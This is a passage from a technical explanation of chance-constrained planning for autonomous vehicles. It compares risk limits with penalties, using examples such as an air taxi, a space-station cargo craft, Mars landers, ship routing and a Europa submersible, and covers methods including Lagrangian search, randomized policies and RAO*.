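With a penalty of 1, the vehicle drove through the obstacle on every map. With a penalty of 10, it drove through on some maps and around on others. With a penalty of 100, it always went around, but the highest risk on any map was 13 times the lowest. Under the 1% limit, the risk of the optimized plans had a standard deviation across maps of less than 0.1 percentage points.

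How far the vehicle must detour to avoid a violation depends on where the obstacle is, so a planner using the same penalty may leave a wide margin on one map and a narrow margin, or none, on another.

The experiment is not a fair test of penalties. Ono and colleagues tried only three penalties, each ten times the last, and even the largest left the average risk well above 1%. They warn that heavy penalties often make a planner too cautious, but they tried none heavy enough to show this. They also applied each penalty unchanged to every map. An operator could instead raise the penalty on each map until the risk fell below 1%, as a planner for Mars landings does.

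The two planners also controlled different vehicles. To keep the MDP small enough to solve, Ono and colleagues let the penalty planner set the velocity directly, while the other planner could set only the acceleration and had to build up speed. The costs are therefore not comparable, and there are no path lengths for the plans made under the limit, so we cannot tell from the results which method finds the better path at the same risk.

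The sizes of the penalties are also hard to interpret. If speed is in map units per step, the formula gives a cost of about 0.2 for driving straight to the goal and about 0.25 for a path of length 1.57. A penalty of 1 should then be more than enough to make the vehicle go around the obstacle. It did not have that effect, so the program probably used different units from the printed formula.

The main finding holds despite these flaws, because a fixed penalty would produce different risks on different maps with any vehicle and in any units. But this variation is a fault only if the user cares about the probability itself. Ono and colleagues concede that a penalty is particularly useful to someone concerned mainly with the cost of failure. The music fan in the earlier example is such a user, since missing the concert costs no more than the ticket. A 1% limit on the probability of missing it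 could force the fan to take the business jet, however high the fare.

### An air taxi with three limits

The search over sides is part of a larger planner, p-Sulu, which can also handle several risk limits and choose the timing of a mission. The user writes the instructions as a chance-constrained qualitative state plan. The plan lists events such as takeoff and landing, the regions the vehicle must be in at or between those events, the shortest and longest times allowed between them, and the risk limits. Each requirement falls under exactly one risk limit.

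Ono and colleagues used this language for three simulated flights of an air taxi from Provincetown to Bedford. On the first flight, the aircraft had to spend two to ten minutes over a scenic area, avoid three no-fly zones and land after 13 to 15 minutes. The table compares p-Sulu's plan with that of Sulu, an older planner that ignores uncertainty.

| Failure | Limit | Risk with Sulu | Risk with p-Sulu |
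|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a runway | 10% | 99.9% | 9.1% |
| Missing the scenic area | 10% | 80.7% | 8.5% |
| Entering a no-fly zone | 0.01% | 37.3% | 0.0027% |

Sulu's plans fail so often because the lowest-cost path usually runs along the boundary of the constraints, where even a small disturbance can violate them. p-Sulu's plans had costs 11.5% to 13.6% higher than Sulu's over the three flights. They took between one and six and a half minutes to compute, which is acceptable before takeoff but too slow for reacting to a moving storm.

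Separate limits prevent the planner from trading one kind of failure for another. If the passenger had stated a single limit of about 20% for all failures, the planner could have used most of it to take shortcuts through the no-fly zones. With penalties, the passenger would have to decide how many missed views are as bad as one such shortcut.

p-Sulu chooses the timing by running a second branch-and-bound search around the first. In an example from Ono and colleagues, a vehicle must pass through region A and then reach region B without hitting an obstacle. The planner considers reaching A at minute 1, 2 or 3. Minute 1 is impossible. For minute 2, the best complete plan has a cost of 8. For minute 3, the planner first ignores B and the obstacle, and finds that reaching A alone has a cost of at least 9. Because this is already more than 8, it rejects minute 3 without planning the rest of the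 route.

The air taxi's limits of 10% are not realistic. Ono explains that he set the disturbance unrealistically high, at 100 meters per one-minute step, to make its effect visible, and then needed high limits to allow for it. For practical problems he suggests limits such as one in a million, which are much harder to confirm by simulation. One version of p-Sulu replans during the trip, so every simulated trip requires its own planning. This takes up to a minute per trip, so a million trips could take about two years.

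### A cargo craft at the space station

The H-II Transfer Vehicle (HTV) was an uncrewed Japanese spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station. Its final approach began 5 km behind the station. It moved to a point 500 meters below the station, then rose to 300 meters below, where it paused and turned around so that it could retreat quickly in an emergency. It paused again at 30 meters and stopped 10 meters from the station, where a robotic arm caught it. From the 500-meter point on, it measured its distance by bouncing a laser off a reflector on the station. This method worked reliably only inside a cone-shaped zone.

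Ono and colleagues planned this approach in simulation. They took the sequence of points from the real missions but added the time limits and two risk limits, 0.5% for leaving the cone and 0.5% for missing any of the points. They measured fuel use by the total change in velocity.

| Planner | Risk of leaving the cone | Risk of missing a point | Velocity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulu | 92% | about 100% | 7.30 m/s |
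| p-Sulu | 0.24% | 0.29% | 7.32 m/s |
| Conventional approach | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 8.73 m/s |

p-Sulu made the approach safe and used 0.3% more fuel than Sulu. Both planners let the spacecraft follow curved paths that use its orbital motion. The conventional approach went up the middle of the cone at constant speed and needed an additional 1.4 m/s of change in velocity, which takes about 12 kg of fuel for a 16,500 kg spacecraft.

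But p-Sulu's plan, which saved the 12 kg, had at least 2,400 times the conventional approach's risk of leaving the cone. The immediate danger of leaving the cone is that the laser loses its reflector, not that the vehicle hits the station. Even so, an operator might gladly use 12 kg more fuel to avoid this near a crewed station. The planner can't take this preference into account, because under a risk limit alone, it gives no credit for safety beyond the limit.

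### A ship planner with a limit and a price

An operator can value that additional safety by using a penalty as well as a limit. In the earlier example with three plans, a 1% limit favored plan B over the safer plan A for only 0.01 more reward. Adding a penalty of 10 for a violation would reverse that choice, because A would then be worth 9.99 and B 9.93. The limit would still rule out plan C, regardless of its reward.

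Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, use risk in both ways to plan routes for autonomous ships. Their planner rates every candidate route with a Bayesian belief network, a model that turns evidence such as water depth, distance to shore and the courses of other ships into probabilities. For each point on the route, the network estimates how likely a collision or a grounding is and how severe it would be. Each level of severity has a weight, from 0 for negligible to 64 for critical and 256 for catastrophic. The average weight, divided by 256, gives an index between 0 and 1 for each type of accident, and the planner combines the two as

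$$r = 1 - (1 - r_{\text{collision}})(1 - r_{\text{grounding}}).$$

The planner then adds up the length of the route, its turns and the risk index along it. With the published settings, one meter at an index of 0.15 adds as much to the total as 136 meters at an index of zero, so the ship will go a long way around to avoid danger. The planner also rejects any stretch on which the index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, so that a long safe route can't make up for a short dangerous passage.

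This limit is not a chance constraint. An index of 0.15 could mean a 15% probability of a catastrophic accident or a 60% probability of a critical one, because a critical accident has a quarter of the weight of a catastrophic one. The limit also applies at each point separately, so a ship could spend the whole voyage just below it. Gezer and colleagues set the network's parameters themselves and did not calibrate them to accident data. They describe the probabilities as a way to compare places, not as accident rates.

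The planner was tested in a simulated entry to the harbor of Kristiansund in Norway, with a ship modeled on a 36-meter research vessel. The planner could make a new plan within about 17 seconds, before the current one went out of date. The same harbor entry was not run with only the risk limit or only the penalty, so the benefit of combining them remains untested.

### Violations between time steps

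The ship planner samples the risk at no more than three points on each straight segment. Segments can be up to 150 meters long, so the samples may be 50 meters apart, and Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that the peak risk may be higher than any sampled value.

p-Sulu has the same weakness, because it checks the vehicle's position only at each time step. The vehicle may be left of an obstacle at one step and above it at the next. Both positions are safe, but the line between them can cut across the corner. The air taxi's steps are a minute long, and at its top speed of 250 m/s it covers 15 km in that time.

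In one test, Ono and colleagues noticed a path that appeared to cross an obstacle between time steps, because p-Sulu applies its constraints only at the steps themselves. The simulated risks of p-Sulu's plans in that test were just under their limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, but the simulations may have missed such crossings if they also checked only the time steps. Ono and colleagues suggest tightening the constraints, which in effect enlarges the obstacle. Shorter steps would also help, but each additional step multiplies the number of ways to pick an edge by four.

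Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, measured how much these gaps can matter for a robot that takes measurements only at intervals. The robot's position becomes less certain between measurements, so it may need a wider margin halfway through an interval than at either end. Their planner calculates how the uncertainty grows and checks the margin along the whole segment. Their tests limited the probability of violating the safety condition to 10% at any one moment, which is weaker than a 10% limit for the whole trip.

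On four obstacle courses of increasing difficulty, a planner that checked the risk only at the measurements kept within the limit in 61%, 14%, 4% and 0% of cases. A second planner, which checked along the whole segment, did so in 100%, 98%, 97% and 91% of cases and took about as long to plan. Some of the difference may come from the first planner's cruder model of motion. The second planner's safety proof covers every moment, but the program checks only a fine grid of moments, so a small error remains between them.

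Constraints that a robot may never break have the same problem. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a paper on robots that move among hidden obstacles, proves safety in continuous time under such constraints. The working version enforces them only at sampled times, so violations remain possible between those times.

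## Choosing a landing site on Mars: the penalty a risk limit implies

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004. Neither could steer after entering the atmosphere, so the operators' last chance to change the landing point was a course correction before arrival. *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis* (Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues) describes how the operators decided whether to make one. One of several factors was the probability of landing in conditions the spacecraft was built to withstand. A probability of at least 91% for Spirit, or 96% for Opportunity, gave no reason to correct the course.

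To calculate the probability, the operators divided each landing area into types of terrain and simulated landings on each type. They then combined two sets of probabilities:

$$P(\text{within limits}) = \sum_i P(\text{terrain } i)\, P(\text{within limits on terrain } i).$$

At Spirit's site, Gusev crater, the plains had a rating of 97.6% and a rougher type of terrain 89.4%. Fresh craters and areas with dangerous winds counted as 0%, although a lander could have survived in many of those craters.

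Before its final course correction, Spirit had only a 38% to 47% probability of landing safely, because the edge of an area rated zero ran close to the middle of its predicted landing area. The correction, eight days before arrival, raised the probability to 97%. Opportunity's probability was formally zero before its correction, because it was going to enter the atmosphere more than two degrees too steeply, beyond the 0.75-degree tolerance, and land outside the mapped area. The correction raised its probability to 99%.

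Spirit's 97% was almost the best possible, since even the safest terrain at Gusev was rated 97.6%. The operators used 91% as a trigger for acting. When they acted, they aimed for a target they had moved about 2 km six months earlier to reduce the risk. They did not accept another 6 percentage points of risk to reach a more interesting landing point. A planner that maximizes reward under a 9% risk limit would have done so if it could.

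A 1% limit would have ruled out landing Spirit at Gusev. The ratings were uncertain by about 2 percentage points, even assuming the hardware and software worked as designed.

### Turning the limit into a penalty

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) cite the two thresholds in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* as examples of what mission operators ask for. Their planner takes a risk limit and looks for the landing policy with the shortest expected drive to the scientific targets.

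The planner is for future landers that can correct their course three times on the way down. The first correction can move the predicted landing point by up to 3 km, the second by 20 m and the third by 6 m. Each leaves a normally distributed error, with a three-standard-deviation value of 500 m for the first correction, 10 m for the second and 2 m for the third. In an earlier version of the model, from *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach* (Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, 2012), the errors at some stages had no probabilities, and the planner assumed the worst case there.

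Controllers on Earth can't make these corrections. When the rover Curiosity landed in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes and a radio signal took 14 minutes to travel between the planets. The planner therefore computes a policy in advance and stores it as a table. The lander uses the table to look up where to aim next from each predicted landing point at each stage.

Ono and colleagues use dynamic programming, which requires a quantity that is a sum over the stages. The probability of at least one violation is not such a sum, so they limit the expected number of violations instead, the shortcut described earlier for constrained MDPs. If landing on a hazard is the only possible violation, the two are equal.

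The planner then charges an amount λ for each violation and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}].$$

In optimization, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and here it works as a penalty. For any fixed λ, ordinary dynamic programming finds the best policy. A higher λ never leads to a higher risk, so the planner can search for the right value:

1. Plan with λ = 0. If the resulting risk is within the limit Δ, the limit makes no difference and the search ends.
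2. Find the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, ignoring the cost. If this is above Δ, no policy can meet the limit.
3. Otherwise, start with one penalty that is too low to meet the limit and one that is high enough.
4. Choose a penalty between the two, solve the problem again and calculate the risk of the new policy. If the risk is above Δ, the new penalty replaces the lower one. If it is below Δ, it replaces the higher one.
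5. Repeat step 4 until further rounds could improve the result only by a negligible amount, then return the policy for the higher penalty.

This resembles the market in which two aircraft bought risk until their demand equaled the limit. Brent's method again picks the next penalty to try. In 40 runs with a limit of 0.1% and randomly placed targets, the search took an average of 16 rounds and about three minutes.

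### Three landings on the same terrain

Ono and colleagues tested the planner on real terrain at a Martian site called East Margaritifer, using images taken from orbit. The map divides a 2 km by 2 km square into one-meter cells, giving four million possible landing points. Steep or rocky cells count as hazards. The map also contains nine scientific targets, labeled A to I, and each landing point is rated by the length of the shortest drive from it that visits a required number of targets.

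| Risk limit | Aims near | Actual risk | Expected drive | Penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | D | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 725.2 m |
| 0.1% | E | 0.016% | 644.82 m | 801.0 m |
| 0.01% | E | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 910.5 m |

Compared with the 0.1% plan, the 1% plan saves 7 m of driving but raises the probability of losing the lander by 0.97 percentage points. Hardly any mission operator would accept that trade. The planner makes it because it adds risk, up to the limit, whenever doing so shortens the drive, however slightly.

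The penalty is in the same unit as the cost, so a 1% limit on this map makes the planner act as if losing the lander were as bad as driving 725 m. An operator who saw that number could tell at once that the limit was too loose.

Even the 7 m difference in average drive seems to come mostly from how crashes are counted. The published cost map appears to give a lander that comes down on a hazard the penalty λ and a drive of zero. If so, the roughly 1% of landers that crash under the first plan lower its average drive by more than 6 m, and the drives of surviving landers would differ by only about a meter between the two plans. The net penalty for a crash would also be about 85 m instead of the full λ of 725 m, because the rover no longer has to drive some 640 m. The planner could avoid this by adding a typical drive to the penalty for every lost lander.

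Other limits can become allowances in the same way. In a simulated Moon landing, Ono and colleagues also limited the duration of the flight. Slower routes let the spacecraft arrive at a steeper angle, which shrinks the area where it may land. Raising the limit from 10 days to 100 reduced the expected drive from 676.5 m to 648.5 m. The planner was not penalized for flight time within the limit, so it was free to add weeks to the journey to shorten the drive by 28 m.

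On the Mars map, a fixed penalty would have worked well. Raising the penalty never raises the risk, so any operator who valued the lander at more than 910.5 m would have got a policy at least as safe as the one for the 0.01% limit. The value would not have had to be accurate, because any plausible value for a Mars lander is far higher. In the earlier experiment with a vehicle passing an obstacle, fixed penalties did badly partly because even the largest one was too small to meet the limit.

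### The jump from D to E

With a limit of 0.1%, the plan's actual risk is only 0.016%, so 84% of the permitted risk goes unused. The gap between the limit and the actual risk is much smaller in the other two plans.

As the penalty rises from 725 m, the risk at first falls gradually. The area around E requires a slightly longer drive than the area around D but has fewer obstacles, and at a penalty of about 800 m it becomes the better choice. The aiming point then jumps from D to E and the risk drops to 0.016% in one step, so no penalty produces a risk of exactly 0.1%.

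There may be a policy that uses more of the limit and has a shorter drive than the one the planner chose. The planner can't find such a policy if, at every penalty, some other policy has a lower total. But it can calculate how much it might be missing. Let h and r be the cost and risk of the chosen policy, and h′ and r′ those of any other policy that meets the limit. The chosen policy has the lowest total at its own penalty, so

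$$h + \lambda r \le h' + \lambda r' \le h' + \lambda\Delta,$$

and therefore

$$h - h' \le \lambda(\Delta - r).$$

The possible loss is at most the penalty per unit of risk multiplied by the unused risk. For the 0.1% limit, this bound is 801 × 0.00084, or about 0.67 m.

The same inequality gives a lower bound, h − λ(Δ − r), on the cost of every policy that meets the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the cost of the best such policy and the highest lower bound that any penalty gives. On this map, with a limit of 0.1%, the gap is at most 0.67 m.

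The published drives are probably these lower bounds, not the expected distances. If they were expected distances, the 0.1% plan would be better than the 0.01% plan even at a penalty of 910.5 m, where the 0.01% plan is supposed to be the best. Adding λ(Δ − r) back removes the contradiction and gives expected drives of 637.88, 645.49 and 645.55 m. The riskier plan then saves 7.6 m instead of 7.0 m.

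Ono and colleagues checked the bound on a simpler version of the landing with only one correction, where a computer can try all four million aiming points. In 100 runs with random targets, the planner's cost was always within the bound, and in 24 of them it found the best point.

In a test on a map with five obstacles, the planner left part of each limit unused. With limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the calculated risks were 8.70%, 0.95% and 0.09%. In 10,000 simulated trips, the vehicle failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of cases. The calculated risks were below the limits because of jumps of the kind just described and the tolerance at which the search stops. The failure rates were lower still because the planner counts a trip with two violations twice.

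### Choosing a plan at random

A planner can use up the rest of the limit by choosing between two policies at random. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver with a risk limit of 1%. Path A has a cost of 20 and a risk of 0.5%, and path B has a cost of 10 and a risk of 1.5%. Only A meets the limit on its own, but if the driver chooses between them by flipping a coin before setting off, the expected cost is 15 and the total risk is exactly 1%.

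Randomizing among policies provably saves at most the duality gap. With K risk limits, the planner never needs to mix more than K + 1 policies, so two are enough when there is a single limit. If the available combinations of risk and cost already form a convex set, there is no gap and randomizing saves nothing.

For the Mars landing with a 0.1% limit, the planner could choose the D plan with probability p and the E plan otherwise, where

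$$0.990\%\,p + 0.016\%\,(1-p) = 0.1\%.$$

This gives p ≈ 8.6%. The expected drive would be about 0.6 m shorter, but roughly one mission in twelve would aim for D and run ten times the permitted risk. If the draw selected D, the operators would know that the landing would exceed their risk limit, and they would have good reason to draw again.

The gain is usually small in less extreme cases too. Ono and colleagues compared random and fixed choices on 200 maps with four obstacles each. The costs were the same on 163 maps, and the random choice had a lower cost on the other 37, often only slightly.

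One of their examples shows a larger gain. On a grid with a 2% risk limit, the planner chose a path of length 98.7 and risk 2.28% with probability 83%, and a path of length 130.8 and risk 0.64% otherwise. The average length was 104.2. Without randomizing, the planner took the long path every time. This comparison may overstate the benefit of randomizing, because the planner found its fixed choice by adjusting a penalty, and that method can miss better policies whose risk lies between those of the two paths.

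### One limit, many prices

The implied penalty also varies between these examples. A planner will choose between two policies at random only if both have the same total at the implied penalty, so the penalty is the difference in cost divided by the difference in risk. On the grid this is 32.1 / 0.0164, or about 1,960 units of length, 15 times the length of the long path.

In another simulation by Ono and colleagues, a vehicle could go through a narrow passage at a cost of 3.692 and a risk of 2.78%, or around the obstacles at a cost of 4.175 and a risk of 0.21%. The limit of 1% implies a penalty of 18.8, which is 4.5 times the cost of the detour. On Mars, with the same limit, the penalty was 1.1 times the expected drive. The grid had the loosest limit of the three and the highest penalty relative to the cost of the trip.

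The same risk limit can therefore imply different values for a vehicle on different missions. An agency that set a limit of 1% for every lander would accept the same risk to save 7 m of driving at one site as to save 7 km at another. It could lose fewer landers for the same total driving by accepting less risk at the first site and more at the second. The two firefighting aircraft could trade risk in this way, using the same penalty on risk for both, because their limit covered the whole team. Separate limits for separate missions rule out that trade.

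For some users that is the purpose of a limit. People who live below a flight path, for example, may insist on a maximum risk for themselves, and would gain nothing from lower risks elsewhere. An agency that would lose only a machine has less reason to insist on the same probability everywhere.

### Safety first as the tightest possible limit

The second step of the landing planner's search finds the lowest attainable risk. If the user sets the limit to exactly this number, only the safest policies remain, and the planner chooses the one with the lowest cost, so safety has lexicographic priority over cost. No policy satisfies a tighter limit. With a limit of 100%, the planner considers only cost.

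Kolobov and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty leads to the same policies for their class of problems. A user can approach the lowest risk either by raising the penalty or by lowering the permitted probability of a violation.

Some planners put success first and expected cost second from the start. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, use this as one of their criteria for problems in which an agent may get stuck in a state from which it can't reach its goal. Their algorithms were up to ten times faster than earlier ones.

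Such a planner needs neither a limit nor a penalty from the user, and it never runs a risk it could avoid. It would not have aimed for D to save 7 m. But on the Mars map it would also accept any length of drive to reduce the risk from 0.0094% to 0.0093%. The hazard map and the error model are far too imprecise to support such a small difference. Spirit's operators could not have ranked landing points so finely either, because their ratings were uncertain by 2 percentage points.

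Setting the limit slightly above the lowest attainable risk avoids this. The user could have the planner report that minimum first, then allow, say, a tenth of a percentage point more. At Gusev, where even the best terrain carried a risk of 2.4%, the limit would have been at least 2.5%. A smoother site would get a stricter limit.

### Learning the weight by trial and error

The landing planner is given the probabilities in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns a policy from repeated real or simulated trials. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, added a risk limit to this method, developing an approach Geibel proposed in 2001. They consider a chemical plant that may explode. The reward is the plant's output, and they think it inappropriate to subtract a penalty for an explosion from it when lives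 are at stake.

Their program maximizes

$$\xi V - \rho,$$

where V is the expected reward, ρ is the probability of ever entering an error state, such as an explosion, and the weight ξ determines how much the reward counts. The program begins with ξ = 0, so that it first learns to make the risk as small as possible. If two actions are equally safe, it prefers the one with the higher reward, which is again safety first. This stage also shows whether the program can meet the limit at all. The program then raises ξ in small steps, learning a new policy each time, until the risk exceeds the limit.

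Dividing the formula by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ, so, as Geibel and Wysotzki note, a weight of ξ is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. Their program therefore does assign a penalty to an explosion, but no person has to choose it. The program starts with an infinite penalty and only lowers it, whereas the landing planner can raise or lower its penalty during the search.

In a first test, an agent moved around a grid of 6 by 6 cells with error states along two edges. One goal lay next to the error states and the other in the opposite corner. Each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction. The risk limit was 13% from every starting cell that was not an error state. The safest policy sent the agent on long detours to the far goal and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest reward had a value of 0.46 but broke the limit in two cells. The program stopped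 at ξ = 0.64 with an intermediate policy that met the limit everywhere. This value of ξ corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6 times the reward for reaching a goal.

The second, more practical test used a tank that receives a varying inflow and feeds a distillation column, which works best when the tank's outflow stays at 0.8. The controller has to keep the tank's level between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps. The table shows the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow for the program and for an analytical method from 2002 that fixes all the outflows in advance.

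| Controller | Limit 20% | Limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical method, fixed outflows | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed outflows | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

At the stricter limit, the learned controller with fixed outflows did worse than the analytical method. The learned controller with access to the tank level did much better than both because it could correct a rising or falling level before it became dangerous.

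The lowest attainable risk also depends on what the controller can observe. In a harder version of the task, the controller also had to keep the concentrations of two substances within set ranges, and the lowest risk the program achieved was 6.2%. Geibel and Wysotzki expect that measuring the inflow would reduce this risk. If a planner reports that no policy can meet a limit, better sensors may therefore be enough to make the limit attainable.

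Geibel and Wysotzki knew that the best policies under a limit are generally random, but they considered only deterministic ones, partly to keep the agent's behavior predictable. They also found that the learned risk and reward did not rise smoothly with the weight ξ. They got better results by choosing the policy with the highest reward among those that met the limit than by taking the largest ξ that met it.

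The learned policies are not guaranteed to meet the risk limit. For the tank, the program represents its estimates with neural networks, which may be inaccurate or fail to converge, so Geibel and Wysotzki had to measure the risk of each finished policy by running it 1,000 times. That is enough to check a limit of 10%, because a policy exactly at the limit would fail about 100 times. It is too few to check a limit of 0.1%, because a policy exactly at the limit would fail only once on average, and one with twice the permitted risk would have a 14% chance of never failing in the test.

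## A vehicle exploring Europa's ocean: plans that branch on what is observed

A submersible exploring the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa would have to build its map as it went, whereas the Mars lander has its map before it arrives. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) uses such a mission to motivate its planner. The vehicle looks for valuable samples, and each sample changes its estimate of what it will find nearby. Its estimate of its own position also becomes less precise the longer it travels, so the probability of hitting an obstacle, which would end the mission, depends on both the places it visits and the order in which it visits them.

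A good plan for this vehicle branches, with one route if the first sample is rich and another if it is poor. The limit on the probability of a collision applies to all the branches together, which makes the best plan hard to find.

### One limit shared by all branches

Suppose the vehicle first takes a sample in open water, at no risk and with no reward. The sample has a 50% chance of being rich, which would suggest that a nearby vent is worth a visit. The vehicle can then enter the vent, skirt it or stay clear.

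| Choice | Risk | Expected reward after a rich sample | Expected reward after a poor sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 2.5% | 30 | 12 |
| Skirt | 1.6% | 20 | 10 |
| Stay clear | 0.2% | 8 | 6 |

With a limit of 1%, the best plan is to skirt the vent after a rich sample and stay clear after a poor one. Its total risk is half of 1.6% plus half of 0.2%, or 0.9%, and its expected reward is 13. Staying clear in both cases would earn only 7.

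The vehicle can skirt the vent after a rich sample only because it takes so little risk after a poor one. If staying clear of the vent after a poor sample had a risk of 0.6% instead of 0.2%, the total risk would be 1.1%, which is over the limit. The vehicle could then no longer skirt the vent after a rich sample, even though nothing about that branch had changed.

In an ordinary MDP, the best action in each situation depends only on what can happen afterward, so a planner can solve each branch separately. Under a chance constraint, the planner has to compare whole policies. Ayton and Williams's largest test has nine moves, with eight possible directions for each move and four possible measurements after it. A policy for this test contains up to 87,381 decisions, so there are about 8 to the power of 87,381 policies.

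### Execution risk

To share out the limit, the planner has to know how much risk still lies ahead on each branch. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\**, use the term execution risk for the probability of a violation from the present point onward, given what the agent has observed and the policy it follows. If the agent can see its own state and a violation ends the mission, then

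$$er(h_t) = r(h_t, a_t) + \sum_{\text{safe } s_{t+1}} p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\, er(h_{t+1}).$$

Here hₜ is the history of states and actions up to step t, and r is the risk of the next action. The execution risk is zero at the end of the mission, and the planner computes earlier values backward from there. If the first sample in the example had a collision risk of 0.3%, the vehicle would have a 49.85% chance of reaching each branch. The execution risk at the start would then be 0.3% + 0.4985 × (1.6% + 0.2%), or about 1.2%.

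An agent that sees its state only through noisy observations may already have broken the condition without knowing it. A submersible could, for example, have drifted into a protected zone. In this case the planner works with the belief bₜ, and r(bₜ) is the probability that the vehicle is in violation now:

$$er(b_t) = r(b_t) + \bigl(1 - r(b_t)\bigr) \sum_{o} \tilde{p}(o \mid b_t, a_t)\, er(b^{o}_{t+1}).$$

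The tilde means that the planner assumes no violation has happened so far when it calculates the probability of each observation o and the belief that follows from it. If the vehicle has a 0.3% chance of being in the zone already and otherwise a 0.5% chance of entering it later, the execution risk is 0.3% + 0.997 × 0.5%, or about 0.8%.

Without this assumption, the planner would count the same violation repeatedly, because a vehicle inside the zone at one step is probably still there at the next. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, justify the assumption by supposing that an agent in a risky state can't act again, so an agent that is still acting must have been safe until then. If a mission can continue after an unnoticed violation, the assumption should be used only in the calculation, and the vehicle's actual belief has to include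 the possibility that it has already failed.

### Pruning the tree

RAO\* is a planner that searches for the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint. It represents the future as an AND-OR graph. At an OR node, the planner picks one action. At an AND node, the environment determines the observation, so the plan needs a response to every observation that could occur.

The planner avoids building the whole graph by using two optimistic estimates for the parts it has not explored. Its estimate of the reward is never too low, and its estimate of the risk is never too high. The search goes as follows:

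1. Find the best policy that appears to meet the limit, using the estimates wherever the graph is unexplored.
2. Explore one of the unexplored nodes that this policy might reach.
3. Update the estimates back to the start, and remove any action that would break the limit even if everything else went as safely as the estimates allow.
4. Repeat until the best policy has no unexplored nodes.

Suppose the submersible could also start by entering a canyon, with a risk of 0.4%. Every route onward passes close to the walls, which adds a further risk of at least 0.7%. The canyon has the highest estimated reward, so a planner guided only by reward would explore it first. But its total risk is at least 0.4% + 0.996 × 0.7%, or about 1.1%, which is above the limit, so RAO\* can discard it without examining any route through it.

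The planner then explores the open-water start. After a poor sample, the lowest available risk is 0.2%, which adds 0.1% to the total. This leaves 0.9% for the other branch. The vehicle enters that branch half the time, so the risk within it can be as high as 1.8%. The risk of entering the vent is higher than this, so that option is ruled out. The same calculation rules out entering the vent after a poor sample.

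```
Start (limit 1%)
├── Canyon: at least 1.1%                 pruned
└── Open water: 0%
    ├── Rich sample (50%): at most 1.8%
    │   ├── Enter: 2.5%                   pruned
    │   ├── Skirt: 1.6%                   chosen
    │   └── Stay clear: 0.2%
    └── Poor sample (50%): at most 1.8%
        ├── Enter: 2.5%                   pruned
        ├── Skirt: 1.6%
        └── Stay clear: 0.2%              chosen
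```

Four of the nine open-water policies remain. Skirting the vent passes the check on each branch taken separately, but a policy that skirts the vent on both has a total risk of 1.6%, so the planner still has to compare combinations.

Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues tested RAO\* on restoring an electricity supply and on autonomous science agents. *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, 2016) combines RAO\* with a scheduler and a programming language for stating chance constraints. The resulting planner, CLARK, is built for missions where it is uncertain how long activities will take.

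If the search has to stop early, the optimistic risk estimate can make a policy appear to meet the limit when it does not. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, give an example with a limit of 2/3. The best policy found so far appears to have a risk of 1/4 because the planner assigns no risk to a part of the tree it has not reached, but the actual risk is 3/4. Their own planner, RAMCP, instead starts with a risk estimate of 1 and lowers it as it finds paths that succeed.

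Khonji and colleagues raise a different objection. They state that RAO\* can report that no policy meets the limit even when one does, but they leave out the example.

### Why the best fixed choices are hard to find

If the planner may choose actions at random, a constrained MDP becomes a linear program. For every state s and action a, the program has a variable x(s, a), the probability that the agent reaches s and takes a there. With r(s, a) again the risk of the action, the planner solves

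$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \le \Delta.$$

Further linear constraints ensure that the agent leaves each safe state as often as it arrives there. Computers can solve such programs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the Europa example, the solution would be to enter the vent after 70% of rich samples and stay clear after the rest, for a reward of 14.65 at a risk of exactly 1%.

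For a deterministic policy, the program also needs a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, which makes it a mixed-integer program. Ayton and Williams note that finding the best deterministic policy for a constrained MDP is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The problem resembles packing the most valuable items into a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. A bolder action on one branch of the plan is like an item whose value is the additional reward and whose weight is the additional risk, and the risk limit is like the weight limit. Khonji and colleagues use this connection to prove that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), even with two steps and an agent that sees its state perfectly. Without the risk limit, planning for a fixed number of steps takes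 polynomial time, even for a POMDP.

They also give an algorithm for plans with a fixed number of steps. It finds a plan with at least 1 − ε times the highest possible reward, where the user chooses ε, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. Only the reward is approximate, so the plan still meets the risk limit. A fixed number of steps is realistic for a self-driving car, which may plan only ten seconds ahead.

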